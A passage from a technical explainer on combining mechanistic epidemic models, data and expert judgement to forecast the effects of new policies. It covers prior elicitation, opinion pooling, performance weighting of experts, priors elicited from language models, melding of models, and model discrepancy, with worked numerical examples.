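Suppose R_t is 1.5 and e is 50%. With 80% compliance, R_t falls to 0.9 and the epidemic shrinks, but with 50% compliance it falls only to about 1.13 and the epidemic keeps growing. An epidemiologist may have good grounds for estimating e but none for estimating compliance, a, which is better left to someone who studies behaviour. The compliance estimate can later be checked, at least roughly, against surveys and mobility data. The facilitator should also ask separately about compliance in week two and in week eight.

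### From three numbers to a prior

The facilitator first has to define the quantity precisely enough that all the experts interpret it the same way. "The fatality rate of the virus" is too vague, because one expert may think of deaths among confirmed cases and another of deaths among everyone infected. A better definition is the share of all people infected in the country in March, with or without symptoms, who die of the disease.

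Facilitators next ask the expert for quantiles. The median is the value that the expert thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile and a 5% chance that it is above the 95th. Facilitators often ask for the extremes first, since people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Some experts find it easier to draw a distribution than to name percentiles. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) describes the roulette method, in which the expert puts chips into bins to form a histogram.

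Suppose an expert gives a median of 0.6% for the IFR, a 5th percentile of 0.3% and a 95th of 1.5%. A lognormal distribution is a natural choice for a quantity that must be positive and has a longer tail upwards. It means that the logarithm of the IFR has a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ (unrelated to the σ in the SEIR model). Its percentiles are

median = e^μ

5th percentile = e^(μ − 1.645σ)

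95th percentile = e^(μ + 1.645σ)

With the IFR in per cent, the median gives μ = ln 0.6 = −0.51. The distance between the outer percentiles gives

σ = (ln 1.5 − ln 0.3) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.49

The fitted distribution has a 5th percentile of 0.27% and a 95th of 1.34%, which does not quite match what the expert said. In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 5th percentile, but this expert's ratios are 2.5 and 2. The facilitator shows the expert the mismatch. Suppose the expert cares most about the upper figure, because hospitals may run out of beds, and on reflection is happy to lower the 5th percentile to 0.25%. Refitting then gives a σ of 0.545 and percentiles of 0.245% and 1.47%, which are close enough. If the expert instead insists on the original numbers, the facilitator should try another family of distributions.

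The expert then needs to see what the prior implies. It gives a 17% chance that the IFR is above 1%. If deaths occur 20 days after infection, it also implies that 20 deaths today came from about 3,300 infections on a single day, with a 90% interval from roughly 1,400 to 8,200. An expert who finds 8,200 absurdly high has a reason to raise the lower end of the prior. But if that judgement comes from an antibody survey that the modellers will also fit, the survey is counted twice.

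This kind of feedback matters more for a policy effect than for an IFR. Few people have an intuition about a 30% fall in R_t, but most epidemiologists can say whether the hospital admissions it implies six weeks later look believable.

Figueira, Conesa and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge and Recursive Bayesian Inference*, also describe treating experts' forecasts of observables as additional data instead of turning them into priors. The forecasts then have their own observation model, which allows for the experts' errors.

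### Averaging two experts who disagree

One expert is rarely enough, and several experts will give several distributions. The simplest way to combine them is the linear pool, a weighted average:

p(x) = Σ_i w_i p_i(x)

Here p_i(x) is expert i's probability density for the value x, and the weights w_i add up to 1. The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities instead:

p(x) = (1/Z) × Π_i p_i(x)^(w_i)

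The constant Z makes the total probability equal 1. When each expert's distribution is normal, with mean m_i and standard deviation s_i, the logarithmic pool is normal too, and its mean m and standard deviation s follow from

1/s² = Σ_i w_i / s_i²

m = s² × Σ_i w_i m_i / s_i²

Suppose two experts estimate R_t under a new set of restrictions. Anna expects 0.8 and Ben expects 1.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The logarithmic pool can give each opinion a weight of ½, which averages them, or a weight of 1, which treats them as separate pieces of evidence.

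| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool, weights of ½ | Logarithmic pool, weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Chance that R_t is between 0.9 and 1.1 | 16% | 68% | 84% |
| Chance that R_t is above 1.2 | 25% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

The linear pool has two peaks, one for each expert. The logarithmic pool has a single peak at 1.0, a value that both Anna and Ben consider unlikely. This difference has a large effect on a forecast of deaths. Over eight generations of infection, an R_t of 0.8 cuts new infections to about a sixth of their starting level, an R_t of 1.0 leaves them unchanged, and an R_t of 1.2 multiplies them by more than four. A hospital that planned from the logarithmic pool would do almost nothing to prepare for the possibility that Ben is right.

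One argument for the logarithmic pool is a standard result set out in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026). Giving each expert a weight of 1 produces exactly the right posterior if the experts' errors are independent, their stated uncertainties are correct and there is no other prior information. Two laboratories that measure the same quantity on different patients come close to meeting these conditions, and their combined estimate should be more precise than either alone. The linear pool can't provide that gain, because its variance is never smaller than the average of the experts' variances.

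Anna and Ben don't fit that description. If both had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, they would differ by 0.4 or more only about once in 200 times. Their disagreement is evidence that at least one of them is overconfident or that the two have different ideas of how people will behave. The linear pool is safer when experts hold conflicting accounts and only one can be right.

The logarithmic pool also gives a value zero probability if any one expert does, whatever the others believe. A common shortcut is to average percentiles, so that the pooled 5th percentile is the mean of the two experts' 5th percentiles. This can be mistaken for a linear pool. For Anna and Ben, it gives a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the logarithmic pool with weights of ½, so it also hides their disagreement.

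### Discussion or a test

It helps to know why Anna and Ben disagree before averaging their judgements. The Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF) centres on discussing such disagreements. The experts first receive training in probability and then write down their own judgements in private. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) lists three methods for this stage: the roulette method; questions about quartiles, which divide the range into four equally likely parts; and questions about tertiles, which divide it into three. The facilitator then shows everyone's distributions, and the group discusses the differences.

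At the end, the group agrees on one distribution to represent what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing all the experts, who can still keep their own views. For this stage, O'Hagan lists the probability method, in which the group judges how likely the quantity is to lie above or below particular values. Discussion may reveal something that averaging would not, such as that Anna was thinking of the first two weeks of the restrictions and Ben of the second month. Both could then be right, and the model would need an R_t that rises over time. However, a senior or talkative member may sway the rest of the group, and a skilled facilitator can only partly prevent this.

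Roger Cooke's classical model uses a test instead. The experts give percentiles for the real questions and for seed questions, whose answers the investigator knows but they don't. Each expert's weight in a linear pool depends on their test results. The method involves no discussion, except perhaps to confirm the final distribution.

Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, give the formulas. If the experts state a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, each true answer falls into one of four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers. Call these shares p_k and the shares the expert actually achieved s_k. The gap between them is

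D = Σ_k s_k × ln(s_k / p_k)

With J seed questions, the calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by chance. Analysts usually approximate it as the probability that a chi-squared variable, here with three degrees of freedom, exceeds 2 × J × D. The information score is higher for narrower distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled distribution the best score.

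Suppose Carla and Dev each answer 20 seed questions. The true answers fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 across Carla's four ranges, so four lie outside her 90% intervals when she should expect two. Her calibration score is 0.62. For Dev, they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half lie outside his intervals, and his score is 0.00014. Colonna and colleagues note that information scores typically vary by a factor of three or less, whereas calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. Dev therefore can't make up for poor calibration by being more certain. Even if his information score were three times Carla's, her weight would be about 1,500 times his.

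A third protocol, IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), combines elements of the other two. The experts estimate privately, discuss their estimates, and then revise them privately. The facilitator averages the revised estimates, usually with equal weights.

### Should better scores earn more weight?

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether Cooke's weights are worth the extra work. Dev's record illustrates the case for them. His 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, but an equal-weight pool of Carla and Dev would still give him half the weight. Users of the method can also explain to a minister why one expert counted for more than another, without appealing to reputation.

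The main objection is that scores on a short test depend on luck as well as skill. Two perfectly calibrated experts can get very different scores on 20 questions. One whose answers fall in the ideal pattern of 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1.0, while one with no answers outside the 90% intervals, split 10 and 10, scores 0.24. If they are equally informative, the first gets about four times the weight of the second, even though a perfectly calibrated expert has a 12% chance of no misses in 20 questions, so such a result is not unusual. Twenty questions are enough to detect an expert as poorly calibrated as Dev, but not to rank two competent experts. Testing the pool on the same questions used to set the weights also makes the weights look better than they are, so a fair comparison needs different questions.

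Evidence from fair comparisons is mixed. Colonna and colleagues, including Cooke, applied the classical model to COVID-19 forecasting by treating 22 forecasting models as the experts. For deaths in 49 states during 2021, the performance-weighted combination was more statistically accurate than an established CDC ensemble but less informative, meaning that its distributions were wider. Colonna and colleagues judged that both performed well. The 22 models had a long run of weekly forecasts to score, which a panel of people convened at the start of an outbreak will not have.

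Hartley (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, tested another alternative to Cooke's weights. The method groups experts who give similar answers, corrects for their calibration and then updates a prior with their answers. In a cross-validation of more than twenty studies, it was more statistically accurate than performance weighting but less informative. Cooke's weights therefore fall somewhere in the middle of a trade-off between accuracy and precision, and a forecaster's choice of method depends partly on how much harm a confident error would do.

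How much the weights matter also depends on the panel. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) compares the methods using language models as the experts. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile when some were unreliable. Weights based on each model's performance in each subject worked better then, because a model could be reliable on one subject and poor on another.

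That last point is a problem for policy forecasts, because a virologist who does well on seed questions about incubation periods has not shown any skill at predicting compliance. Ideal seed questions would be about the effects of past policies on R_t, but those effects are themselves estimates, and a seed question needs a known answer. The best substitute is an observable quantity, such as the number of hospital admissions in a foreign region a month after its schools closed. A sensible compromise is to use seed questions to find experts like Dev and give the rest roughly equal weights, unless there are enough relevant questions to justify finer distinctions.

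### Overconfidence, anchoring and shared information

Dev's problem is common. Hartley found significant overconfidence among experts in studies that ranged from healthcare to volcanoes. Training helps, especially practice questions with immediate feedback. It also helps to ask experts to imagine that the truth fell outside their interval and to explain how. If an expert has a track record, the analyst can also use it to widen the intervals. When 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time and errors are roughly normal, the intervals need to be about 2.4 times as wide. On the log scale, that correction would widen the 90% interval of the IFR prior above from 0.25%–1.5% to about 0.07%–5.3%. So wide a prior would fairly represent what such an expert knows, though many modellers would find it unhelpful.

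Experts also anchor on numbers they have recently seen. At a workshop in November 2024, Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues asked public health officials to predict the peak number of flu hospitalisations in Pennsylvania that winter (*Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, 2025). The officials had five minutes and some background data. Peaks in the previous three seasons had been 200, 1,299 and 933, and several officials said they had started from those figures. One admitted to a heavy bias towards the most recent season. The actual peak was 4,318. As a group, the officials had given that outcome a probability of 5%, and a simple computer model that also relied on past seasons had given it 7%.

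The officials did use knowledge that was not in the model. They gave a peak below 200 only a 3% chance, compared with the model's 21%. On a second question, about the share of flu cases that would be of the H3 subtype, their distribution was narrower than the model's and gave the true result a 25% probability, compared with the model's 6%. A narrow distribution is therefore not always a sign of overconfidence, but two questions from one season are too few to show which group was better calibrated.

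In a pandemic, experts often anchor on a published model. If a famous group projects an R_0 of 2.4, experts may answer 2.4 with a small range around it, and a modeller who uses that range as a prior is only reusing the published estimate. The remedy is to collect experts' estimates privately before any of them sees the model's output, then show them several models together and let them revise. Asking each expert which studies they relied on reveals the anchor.

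Those lists of studies also reveal shared information, which makes a panel look more informative than it is. Suppose ten experts each have a standard deviation of 0.1 for R_t. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a standard deviation of 0.1/√10, or about 0.03. If every pair of errors has a correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.5 and n = 10, the standard deviation is 0.074, and the ten experts are less informative than two independent ones. Inviting more people from the same research network would hardly help. A panel needs people whose evidence differs, such as a clinician, a behavioural scientist and someone who worked on an outbreak abroad. For experts who have read the same three papers, Hartley's grouping is a reasonable remedy, since it stops a large group with one opinion from outvoting a small group with another.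 The logarithmic pool with weights of 1 is the worst choice here, because Zou and Liu show that if all the experts share a bias, adding more of them concentrates the pooled distribution more tightly around the wrong value.

### Priors from language models

Eliciting distributions from experts is slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers over several anonymous rounds, takes three to four months. An epidemic can double in size many times in that period, so researchers have tried asking large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, for the distributions instead.

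Their central estimates contain some information. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for priors on statistics calculated from real datasets, such as the average weight of American adults with a particular combination of conditions. The priors were about as informative as five observations. On the health questions, combining five real observations with one model's prior gave a better estimate about 70% of the time than combining them with a flat prior. With 30 observations the advantage had disappeared, because the data then largely determined the estimate.

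The models' stated uncertainty is much less reliable. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 questions and found that their 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort did not consistently help. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time on average. Newer models still have this problem on a related task. In *CausalDS* (2026), where models estimate the effects of treatments from data they are given, GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true value 46% of the time.

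Asking a language model the same question many times is no substitute for consulting a panel of experts. Zou and Liu asked two models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, for priors on regression coefficients, and the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and companies. An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Much of the shared error arose because the models gave each factor's effect on its own, when the regression needed its effect with the other factors held fixed. A human expert could make the same mistake by attributing a fall in R_t to school closures when shops and offices were closing too.

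Comparisons with human panels are rarer. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study in which ice-sheet experts had used Cooke's protocol to estimate future sea-level rise, this time giving five invented expert roles to each of two language models. For 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels had a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. Nobody yet knows which is closer, and the models may have seen the original study in training. The human panel's performance-weighted and equal-weight medians were close, so replacing people with models changed the estimate much more than changing the experts' weights did.

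Recalibration can correct the intervals in some settings. Hobor and colleagues used a method called conformal prediction. On questions with known answers, they measured how large the errors were relative to the stated intervals, then widened new intervals by the factor that would have covered 95% of those answers. This brought most of the models' intervals close to 95% coverage. The method also works for human experts, but it assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, and questions about the effect of an untried policy may not.

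Zou and Liu instead kept the language model's central estimate, ignored its stated uncertainty and used the data to set the width of the prior. This cut the harm from a wrong central estimate to a quarter of what it was with one standard choice of prior width. But across 18 further problems, the language model's estimates improved predictions on six and worsened them on four. Setting the width this way also requires data that bear on the quantity in question, and before a new policy starts, the country considering it has produced none.

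## How are the model, the data and the experts combined?

For a policy that nobody has tried, experts have to judge how far it will reduce R_t, while the data show how many people are infected now and how fast the virus is spreading. A forecaster can join both to the mechanistic model in one formula:

p(z | a, y, E) = ∫∫ p(z | x_T, θ, a) × p(x_T, θ | y, E) dx_T dθ

The left side is the conditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome z, such as the number of deaths in the next two months, if policy a is in force, given the data y and the experts' statements E. The integrals average over every possible hidden state today, x_T, and every possible set of parameters, θ, which here includes the effect of the policy.

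The first factor, p(z | x_T, θ, a), is the mechanistic model run forward from today. If the forecaster knew how many people were infected and exactly how much the policy would cut transmission, this factor alone would be the forecast, and the only remaining uncertainty would come from chance. The policy appears only in this factor, because a lockdown that starts tomorrow cannot change how many people are infected today.

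The second factor is the posterior, which determines how much each combination of state and parameters counts in the average. It extends the formula that Birrell and colleagues use for the hidden course of an epidemic by adding a factor for the experts:

p(x_(1:T), θ | y, E) ∝ p(y | x_(1:T), θ) × p(E | x_(1:T), θ) × p(x_(1:T) | θ) × p(θ)

Multiplying the factors for y and E assumes that the experts' errors are independent of the errors in the data. This assumption is often false, since most experts have seen the data.

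The forecaster approximates this average by running the model forward from many posterior draws. Using the same draws for every policy also gives a distribution for the difference between any two policies, because the two runs from each draw start from the same epidemic.

A forecaster can include experts' knowledge in this formula through the prior, p(θ), or as noisy observations, through p(E | x_(1:T), θ). The forecaster can also keep the experts' forecast separate and combine it with the model's forecast afterwards, or use a pipeline in which each stage takes in the estimates from the one before.

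### Expert beliefs as a prior

Suppose the data from the current policy give R_t a median of 1.3 with a log standard deviation of 0.05, which means an error of about 5% either way is typical. Experts expect a new policy to multiply R_t by 0.7, with a log standard deviation of 0.2. On the log scale the two quantities add, so if their errors are independent, R_t under the new policy has

median = 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91

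log standard deviation = √(0.05² + 0.2²) = 0.206

On the log scale, R_t = 1 lies ln(1/0.91)/0.206 = 0.46 standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution, so the chance that R_t is below 1 is 68%. The experts' multiplier accounts for 94% of the variance, so doubling the data from the old policy would hardly narrow the forecast.

If R_t then stays constant, the fourth generation of infections is R_t⁴ times the size of the current one. Raising R_t to the fourth power multiplies its log standard deviation by four, to 0.82.

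Some weeks after the policy starts, new data suggest an R_t of 1.05 with a log standard deviation of 0.1. Bayes' rule weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. The precisions are 23.5 for the earlier forecast and 100 for the new data, so the data get 81% of the weight:

ln R_t = 0.19 × ln 0.91 + 0.81 × ln 1.05 = 0.022

This gives a median of about 1.02 and a log standard deviation of 0.09. The table shows both distributions projected over four generations, both starting from 1,000 new infections.

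| | Before the policy starts | After the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Median R_t | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Chance that R_t is below 1 | 68% | 40% |
| Infections in the fourth generation, median | 690 | 1,090 |
| Infections in the fourth generation, 90% interval | 180 to 2,660 | 600 to 1,970 |
| Infections in the fourth generation, mean | 960 | 1,160 |

The means show why the formula averages over the unknowns instead of using a best estimate of each. In a forecast made before the policy starts, the epidemic will probably shrink, and using only an R_t of 0.91 would give a prediction of 690 infections. But the mean is 960, almost as many as at the start, because infections are so much higher when the policy works less well than expected. New infections have a one in ten chance of at least doubling.

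The new data also weaken the policy's estimated effect, raising the multiplier's median from 0.70 to 0.78. The estimate of R_t under the old policy barely moves, from 1.30 to 1.31, because earlier data had already determined it well. This update assumes that nothing else affecting R_t changed. If colder weather raised R_t at the same time, the policy may have worked as well as the experts expected.

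### Experts who predict outcomes

Davydenko and Fildes (2012), in *A Joint Bayesian Forecasting Model of Judgment and Observed Data*, object that experts usually can't state a probability distribution for a model's parameters. Product managers, whose sales forecasts they had in mind, can predict next year's total sales but not the coefficients of a regression. They therefore treat each expert forecast as a noisy observation of the future:

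E_j = h_j(z) + v_j

Here h_j(z) is the quantity the expert was asked to predict, such as total hospital admissions over the next quarter, and v_j is the expert's error. The spread of v_j comes from the expert's past forecasts or, if there are none, from the expert's own estimate. The model finds the weekly admissions that best agree with both the data so far and the predicted total, and it can update them every week without consulting the expert again.

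Suppose an expert predicts that new infections will halve over four generations under the new policy, and similar past predictions had errors with a log standard deviation of 0.8. Since 0.5^(1/4) is 0.84, the prediction is equivalent to an estimate of 0.84 for R_t with a log standard deviation of 0.8/4 = 0.2. If the expert's errors were independent of those in the earlier estimate of 0.91, combining the two estimates would give a median of 0.87 and a log standard deviation of 0.14.

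When the distributions are normal, a prior with a given mean and standard deviation has exactly the same effect as an observation with that value and that error. What distinguishes the noisy-observation approach is that the modeller can give the expert an error different from the one the expert stated. In the version that Figueira and colleagues describe, the expert's answer depends on the model's prediction as follows:

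expert's answer = α × (model's prediction) + u

Both are on a transformed scale, such as logs. A scaling factor α near 1 means the expert agrees with the other data, and u represents the remaining error. Another parameter rescales the expert's reported uncertainty, so the model can correct for intervals that are too narrow. But the modeller can estimate α and the rescaling only from cases that have both expert answers and real data. For a single forecast about an untried policy, the modeller has to take them from the expert's record on other questions.

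Some experts have beliefs about both the parameters and the outcomes, and these may not agree. Bayesian melding, which Poole and Raftery set out in 2000 after earlier work on whale populations, combines them. A prior on a model's inputs, θ, implies a prior on its outputs, ρ, because the model turns one into the other. Call this implied prior p*(ρ), and call the experts' direct beliefs about the outputs p(ρ). Melding joins the two in a logarithmic pool:

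p_pooled(ρ) ∝ p*(ρ)^α × p(ρ)^(1−α)

In this formula α is the weight on the implied prior, not Figueira's scaling factor. The modeller then works back from each output to the inputs that produce it, and updates on the data as usual.

In *Probabilistic projections of HIV prevalence using Bayesian melding*, Alkema, Raftery and Clark (2007) applied the method to the model that the United Nations' AIDS programme used for national estimates. The model had four uncertain inputs: the rate of infection, the year the epidemic began, the share of people initially at risk and the change in behaviour as people saw others die. The priors on these inputs were deliberately vague, with the rate of infection, for example, allowed to be anything from 0 to 15. Experts knew more about the outputs, for example that prevalence in a country had been below 10% in 1980.

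The researchers drew many sets of inputs from the priors and ran the model for each. They discarded every run that broke the experts' limits on prevalence. They weighted each remaining run by the probability it gave to the observed results of HIV tests at antenatal clinics, then resampled the runs in proportion to those weights. In urban Uganda, where prevalence had peaked at about 28% around 1990, the method gave a 95% interval of 2% to 7% for prevalence in 2010.

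The same step applies to the policy example. Suppose the experts who chose the multiplier are also sure that infections will not double within four generations, but their prior gives doubling a 10% chance. Discarding the draws in which infections double raises the chance that R_t is below 1 from 68% to 75%. If the limit had removed nearly every draw, the experts' beliefs about the multiplier and about infections would have been incompatible, at least under this model. A hard limit is risky because later data cannot restore a value it has ruled out. A prior that makes doubling very unlikely but not impossible would be safer.

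### Combining finished forecasts

A forecaster who can't change the model, or can't see inside it, can still combine its forecast with other people's. The linear pool described earlier does this with a weighted average of distributions. Stacking is a way of choosing the weights. It finds the weights that would have given the combined forecast the best average score on past outcomes that the models had not used:

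minimise over w: (1/m) × Σ_i S(Σ_k w_k p_k, z_i)

Here p_k is model k's forecast distribution, z_i is one of m past outcomes, and S is a score for which lower is better, such as the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to the outcome. The weights are at least zero and add up to 1.

Bayesian model averaging instead weights each model by the probability that it is the true one. Silk, Bowman and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*, warn that, as data accumulate, this tends to put all the weight on a single model, even when every model is wrong. In an invented example covering 20 weeks, model A gives the observed outcome a probability of 0.4 in 12 weeks and 0.1 in the other 8, while model B does the reverse. Across all 20 weeks, the outcomes are 4¹² / 4⁸ = 256 times as probable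 under A, so averaging that starts from equal probabilities gives A 99.6% of the weight. Stacking gives A two thirds, because it takes into account that B is useful in the weeks when A does badly.

Silk and colleagues tested several combinations of nine models that British research teams had supplied to the government. The forecasts covered four overlapping two-week periods in June and July 2020. They did not have the full distributions needed for proper stacking, so they reconstructed them from percentiles and made each model's weight inversely proportional to its recent errors. The table shows the forecasts' weighted interval scores, which penalise wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them, so lower is better.

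| | Daily deaths | Hospital beds in use | Intensive care beds in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 3.03 | 33.2 | 4.28 |
| Combination with equal weights | 2.25 | 27.6 | 4.07 |
| Combination weighted by recent performance | 2.16 | 24.5 | 3.80 |

Most of the improvement in forecasts of deaths came from combining the models, and weighting them unequally added little. Silk and colleagues also tried two methods that fitted a regression to the models' predictions. One had the best score of all for hospital beds and the other for intensive care beds, but neither beat the performance-weighted combination for deaths. A single model often gave the best forecast for a particular region, but the best model varied between regions, so nobody could have reliably picked it beforehand.

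Performance weights are harder to justify for a forecast about a new policy, because stacking needs past outcomes and an untried policy has none. Weights learned under the old policy favor models that extend current trends well, which may not help once the policy changes. Every forecast in the pool must also assume the same policy, which is why Jan K found the Metaculus predictions so hard to use.

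Combining finished forecasts also means that no source is used to revise another. In the policy example, a linear pool with equal weights on the earlier forecast (0.91) and the new data (1.05) gives a 49% chance that R_t is below 1, compared with 40% in the posterior. The posterior is more suitable here because the new data directly test the earlier forecast, whereas Anna's and Ben's estimates are rival accounts.

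### Passing estimates along a pipeline

The EpidemicForecasting project was founded partly out of concern that modellers were using confirmed cases as an input when they needed the true number of infections. In 2020, it asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to estimate unknown quantities for a few countries. It used their answers to calibrate some parameters, extended the results to every country with several simple mathematical models, and fed them into a large epidemic model. Users of the public dashboard chose a response strategy and its strength and saw the projected epidemic.

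Jan K, the founder, says the dashboard at one point had the best worldwide estimates of true case numbers, which often differed from confirmed cases by a factor of 10 or 100, but gives no comparison with other estimates. The design was practical because superforecasters couldn't have made separate estimates for every country each week, and because the team could use an existing epidemic model without rebuilding it. Forecasters can also predict R_t itself for use in a simulation model.

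If one stage of a pipeline passes on only a best estimate, the uncertainty is lost, and if it passes on a separate distribution for each quantity, the correlations between them are lost. Suppose the number of infections and the infection fatality ratio each have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, but data on past deaths reduce the standard deviation of their product to 0.05. The expected number of deaths among people already infected might then be 100, with a 90% interval of 92 to 109. If the next stage receives infections and the fatality ratio as independent distributions, the interval widens to 50 to 200. Passing on joint draws, each with a value for both quantities, preserves the correlation and keeps the interval narrow.

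Information in a simple pipeline also moves in only one direction. If later hospital data suggest that the superforecasters overestimated infections, the final model cannot correct their first-stage estimate.

A study of pandemic influenza in England shows how statisticians can join separate models more carefully. *Analysing Multiple Epidemic Data Sources* (De Angelis and Presanis, 2018) explains that by the third wave, in 2010–11, daily hospital reports came from only 23 hospital trusts, down from 129, and recorded no deaths. To estimate severity, researchers therefore added weekly counts of flu patients in intensive care, which covered everyone present rather than new admissions. A steady 100 patients could mean 10 admissions a day with stays of 10 days, or 20 a day with stays of five days. One model estimated total admissions from the weekly counts, and another estimated severity from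 other sources. Both models included the number of confirmed intensive care admissions, but gave it different priors.

The original study fitted the intensive care model first, approximated its result with a normal distribution and passed that to the severity model. Goudie, Presanis and colleagues (2016), in *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding*, show how to build a single joint model instead. With φ for the shared quantity, ψ_1 and ψ_2 for each model's other unknowns, and Y_1 and Y_2 for its data, the joint model is

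p(φ, ψ_1, ψ_2, Y_1, Y_2) = p_pool(φ) × p_1(ψ_1, Y_1 | φ) × p_2(ψ_2, Y_2 | φ)

The method replaces each model's own prior for φ with one pooled prior, p_pool(φ), and leaves the rest of both models unchanged. Data from either model can then change the estimate of φ and, through it, the estimates of the other model's unknowns.

The modeller has to choose the pooled prior, which can be a linear or logarithmic pool of the original priors, or the prior from one model if that model has the better information. Goudie and colleagues show that the usual pipeline, with its normal approximation, is roughly equivalent to multiplying the two priors together. The product is convenient to compute but often narrower than anyone's actual beliefs.

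*Combining chains of Bayesian models with Markov melding* (2021) extends the method to chains, in which neighbouring models share a quantity. For example, an antibody model and a transmission model might share the total number infected, while the transmission model and a hospital model share daily infections. *Chained Markov melding using divide and conquer sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) develops a way to compute such chains. Models are easier to join if their builders planned for it, and in *Interoperability of statistical models in pandemic preparedness* (2021), Nicholson, Blangiardo and colleagues argue for designing surveillance models together, using estimates of COVID-19 prevalence and reproduction numbers in England as examples.

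### Counting the same evidence twice

All these methods can give too narrow a forecast if the same evidence enters more than once. For example, the average of two independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a standard deviation of 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, the average still has a standard deviation of 0.2, but a formula that assumes independence gives 0.14.

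Experts who anchor on published figures repeat data that the forecast already uses. Suppose that, after the new policy starts, an expert sees the estimate of 1.05 on a government website and tells the forecaster that R_t is about 1.05, give or take 10%. If the forecaster enters this as another observation, the chance that R_t is below 1 falls from 40% to 31%, although there is no new information. Even if the expert adds their own knowledge, part of their answer still repeats the data.

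The policy example reduces this problem by using the data to estimate the current R_t and asking the experts only for the multiplier. An expert asked directly for R_t under the new policy would have to start from some estimate of today's R_t, probably the published one. The multiplier can still duplicate evidence, for instance if the experts base it on a study of another country that the modeller also includes.

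If the duplication is unavoidable, the modeller can represent it. Figueira and colleagues add an error term whose values are correlated between experts, so that ten experts who made the same mistake don't count as ten separate sources. The example above would also need a dependence between the experts' errors and the errors in the data. The strength of these correlations usually has to come from judgement, but even a rough value is better than assuming zero.

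In a pipeline, the duplicated evidence may be a prior. Suppose an expert's prior for ln R_t has a standard deviation of s_0 = 0.2, and the first model updates it to s = 0.1. If the second model starts from the same expert's prior and then adds the first model's result, the prior counts twice. Goudie and colleagues give a correction, which for a single normal quantity is

1/s_c² = 1/s² − 1/s_0²

This leaves only the data's contribution, which has a standard deviation s_c of 0.115. A similar formula corrects the mean. Combining the corrected result with the expert's prior gives the correct standard deviation of 0.1, whereas the uncorrected pipeline gives 0.089.

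### Allowing for errors in the model

The formula so far assumes that some set of parameters makes the mechanistic model exactly right. No epidemic model is that good. Real people don't mix evenly, for instance, and their behaviour varies from week to week. Model discrepancy is the difference between the model and reality that remains even at the best parameter values:

reality = model(θ) + discrepancy

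A forecaster who leaves out error in the model's structure treats every gap between the model and the data as either noise or a reason to change the parameters. Swallow and colleagues warn that this overfits the past and makes forecasts overconfident, because a badly fitting model can still produce a very narrow posterior. Suppose each week's data measure ln R_t with an error of 0.2. After 100 weeks with a constant R_t, the posterior standard deviation is 0.02. If the model's structure is typically wrong by 0.1, the real uncertainty is √(0.02² + 0.1²), or about 0.102, and more data would reduce only the 0.02.

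In the policy example, adding a discrepancy of 0.1 to ln R_t after the new data widens the 90% interval for the fourth generation from 600–1,970 infections to 450–2,640.

One established method, Kennedy and O'Hagan's, estimates the parameters and the discrepancy together. Swallow and colleagues consider it good for prediction, but the data mainly determine the sum of model and discrepancy, not the size of each, which matters when the policy changes. Suppose the model predicts 800 infections and the true number is 1,000. The model's transmission rate may be too low, or the missing 200 may be travellers infected abroad, and both explanations fit the current data perfectly. If the transmission rate is too low, a policy that halves contacts should reduce infections to 500. If the missing 200 are travellers, it should reduce them only to 600, because it halves only the other 800.

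History matching avoids choosing a single best fit. It rules out parameter values whose predictions are too far from the data, using a measure called implausibility:

implausibility = |data − model(θ)| / √(V_data + V_emulator + V_discrepancy)

The three variances are for errors in the data, for the emulator (a fast statistical approximation to the model) and for the discrepancy. Modellers commonly reject parameter values whose implausibility is above 3. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 hospital admissions, the data show 1,300, and the standard deviations are 50 for the data and 30 for the emulator. If the modeller allows for no discrepancy, the implausibility is 5.1 and these parameter values are rejected. Adding a standard deviation of 100 for the discrepancy lowers the implausibility to 2.6, so the values remain possible.

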